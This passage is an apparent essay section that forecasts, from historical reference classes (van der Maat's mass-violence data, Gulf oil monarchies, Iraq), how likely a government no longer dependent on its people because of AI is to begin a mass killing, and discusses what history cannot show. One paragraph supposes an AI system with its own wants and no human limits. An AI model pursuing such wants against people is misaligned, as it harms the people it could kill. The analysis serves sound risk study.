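### A worked forecast

Suppose AI frees a government from depending on its people. To estimate from history how likely that government is to begin a mass killing within the next 30 years, we have to choose a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar enough for their rate of mass killing to serve as an estimate.

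Van der Maat's data on mass violence is a reasonable place to start. Between 1950 and 2004, campaigns that killed at least 10,000 people a year began 12 times in 2,564 country-years, a rate of 0.47% a year. If the rate stays constant, the chance of at least one in 30 years is

1 − (1 − 0.0047)^30 ≈ 13%

If we expect AI to set off struggles between leaders and their rivals, we could use only the years with signs of rivalry. The yearly rate is then 2.05%, which gives a 46% chance over 30 years if the rivalry lasts the whole time. Rivalry rarely lasts that long, and if it lasted for only three of those years, the chance would fall back to about 13%.

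AI is different because the government no longer needs its people, and neither group of cases was chosen for that. Oil states are a closer match. The six Arab monarchies of the Persian Gulf had about 330 country-years in total from 1971 to 2025, and none killed 10,000 of its own residents in a year. This doesn't rule out some risk, because if the true rate were 0.9% a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no cases in 330 country-years.

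| Reference class | Campaigns begun | Yearly rate | Chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of van der Maat's country-years | 12 in 2,564 | 0.47% | 13% |
| Only those with signs of rivalry | 6 in 292 | 2.05% | 46% |
| Gulf monarchies, 1971–2025 | 0 in 330 | 0 to about 0.9% | 0 to about 24% |
| Gulf monarchies and Iraq, 1971–2025 | 1 in 385 | 0.26% | 8% |

The last row adds Iraq, another oil state, whose army killed at least 50,000 Kurds in 1988. It is debatable whether Iraq belongs, because the killings were partly a campaign against guerrillas, and Van der Maat left out such campaigns. There are so few cases that without Iraq, the oil states appear to have had no risk at all.

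The oil states are evidence against the simplest version of the pessimistic argument, since most of them didn't massacre people they could have done without. But they still needed human soldiers, and foreign workers to keep their economies running. The United States also protected several of them, which might have made their rulers feel safer.

The expected number of deaths depends even more on how large the worst campaigns would be. Suppose the yearly rate is 0.47% and an average campaign kills 1% of the population. The expected toll is 4.7 deaths per 100,000 people per year, much less than many states have saved by reducing murder. Now suppose that without any need for survivors, one campaign in 50 would kill everyone. The average campaign then kills

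0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 3%

of the population, and the expected toll rises to 14. If one campaign in ten would kill everyone, it is 51. The campaigns happen just as often in all three cases. As with wars, the tail of the distribution matters more than the typical case, and here the size of that tail is a guess.

I would use these numbers to set a starting estimate of roughly 10%, then adjust it substantially based on who controls the AI and what limits they face. These data don't support a precise answer.

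### What history can't supply

No government has ever ruled without human help, so we can't measure what happens when rulers no longer need it. Oil states and colonies only show what happened when rulers needed less help. We also can't learn from history what an AI system would want. Even Stalin needed food and sleep, aged and had to die, and an AI system would share none of those limits.

The record also can't contain a human extinction, because nobody would have survived to write it down. We would find that humanity had survived however dangerous the past was, so its survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

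Past governments also mostly failed separately. False harvest reports by Mao's officials contributed to famine in China, but not in India. If 100 countries each have a 0.47% yearly risk of mass killing and their risks are independent, a mass killing will begin somewhere about every two years on average. If all 100 rely on the same AI system and can fail only together, mass killing will begin about once every 214 years on average, but in every country at once. The average risk to each person is the same in both cases, but in the second there is a 63% chance that a century of records would contain no mass killing.
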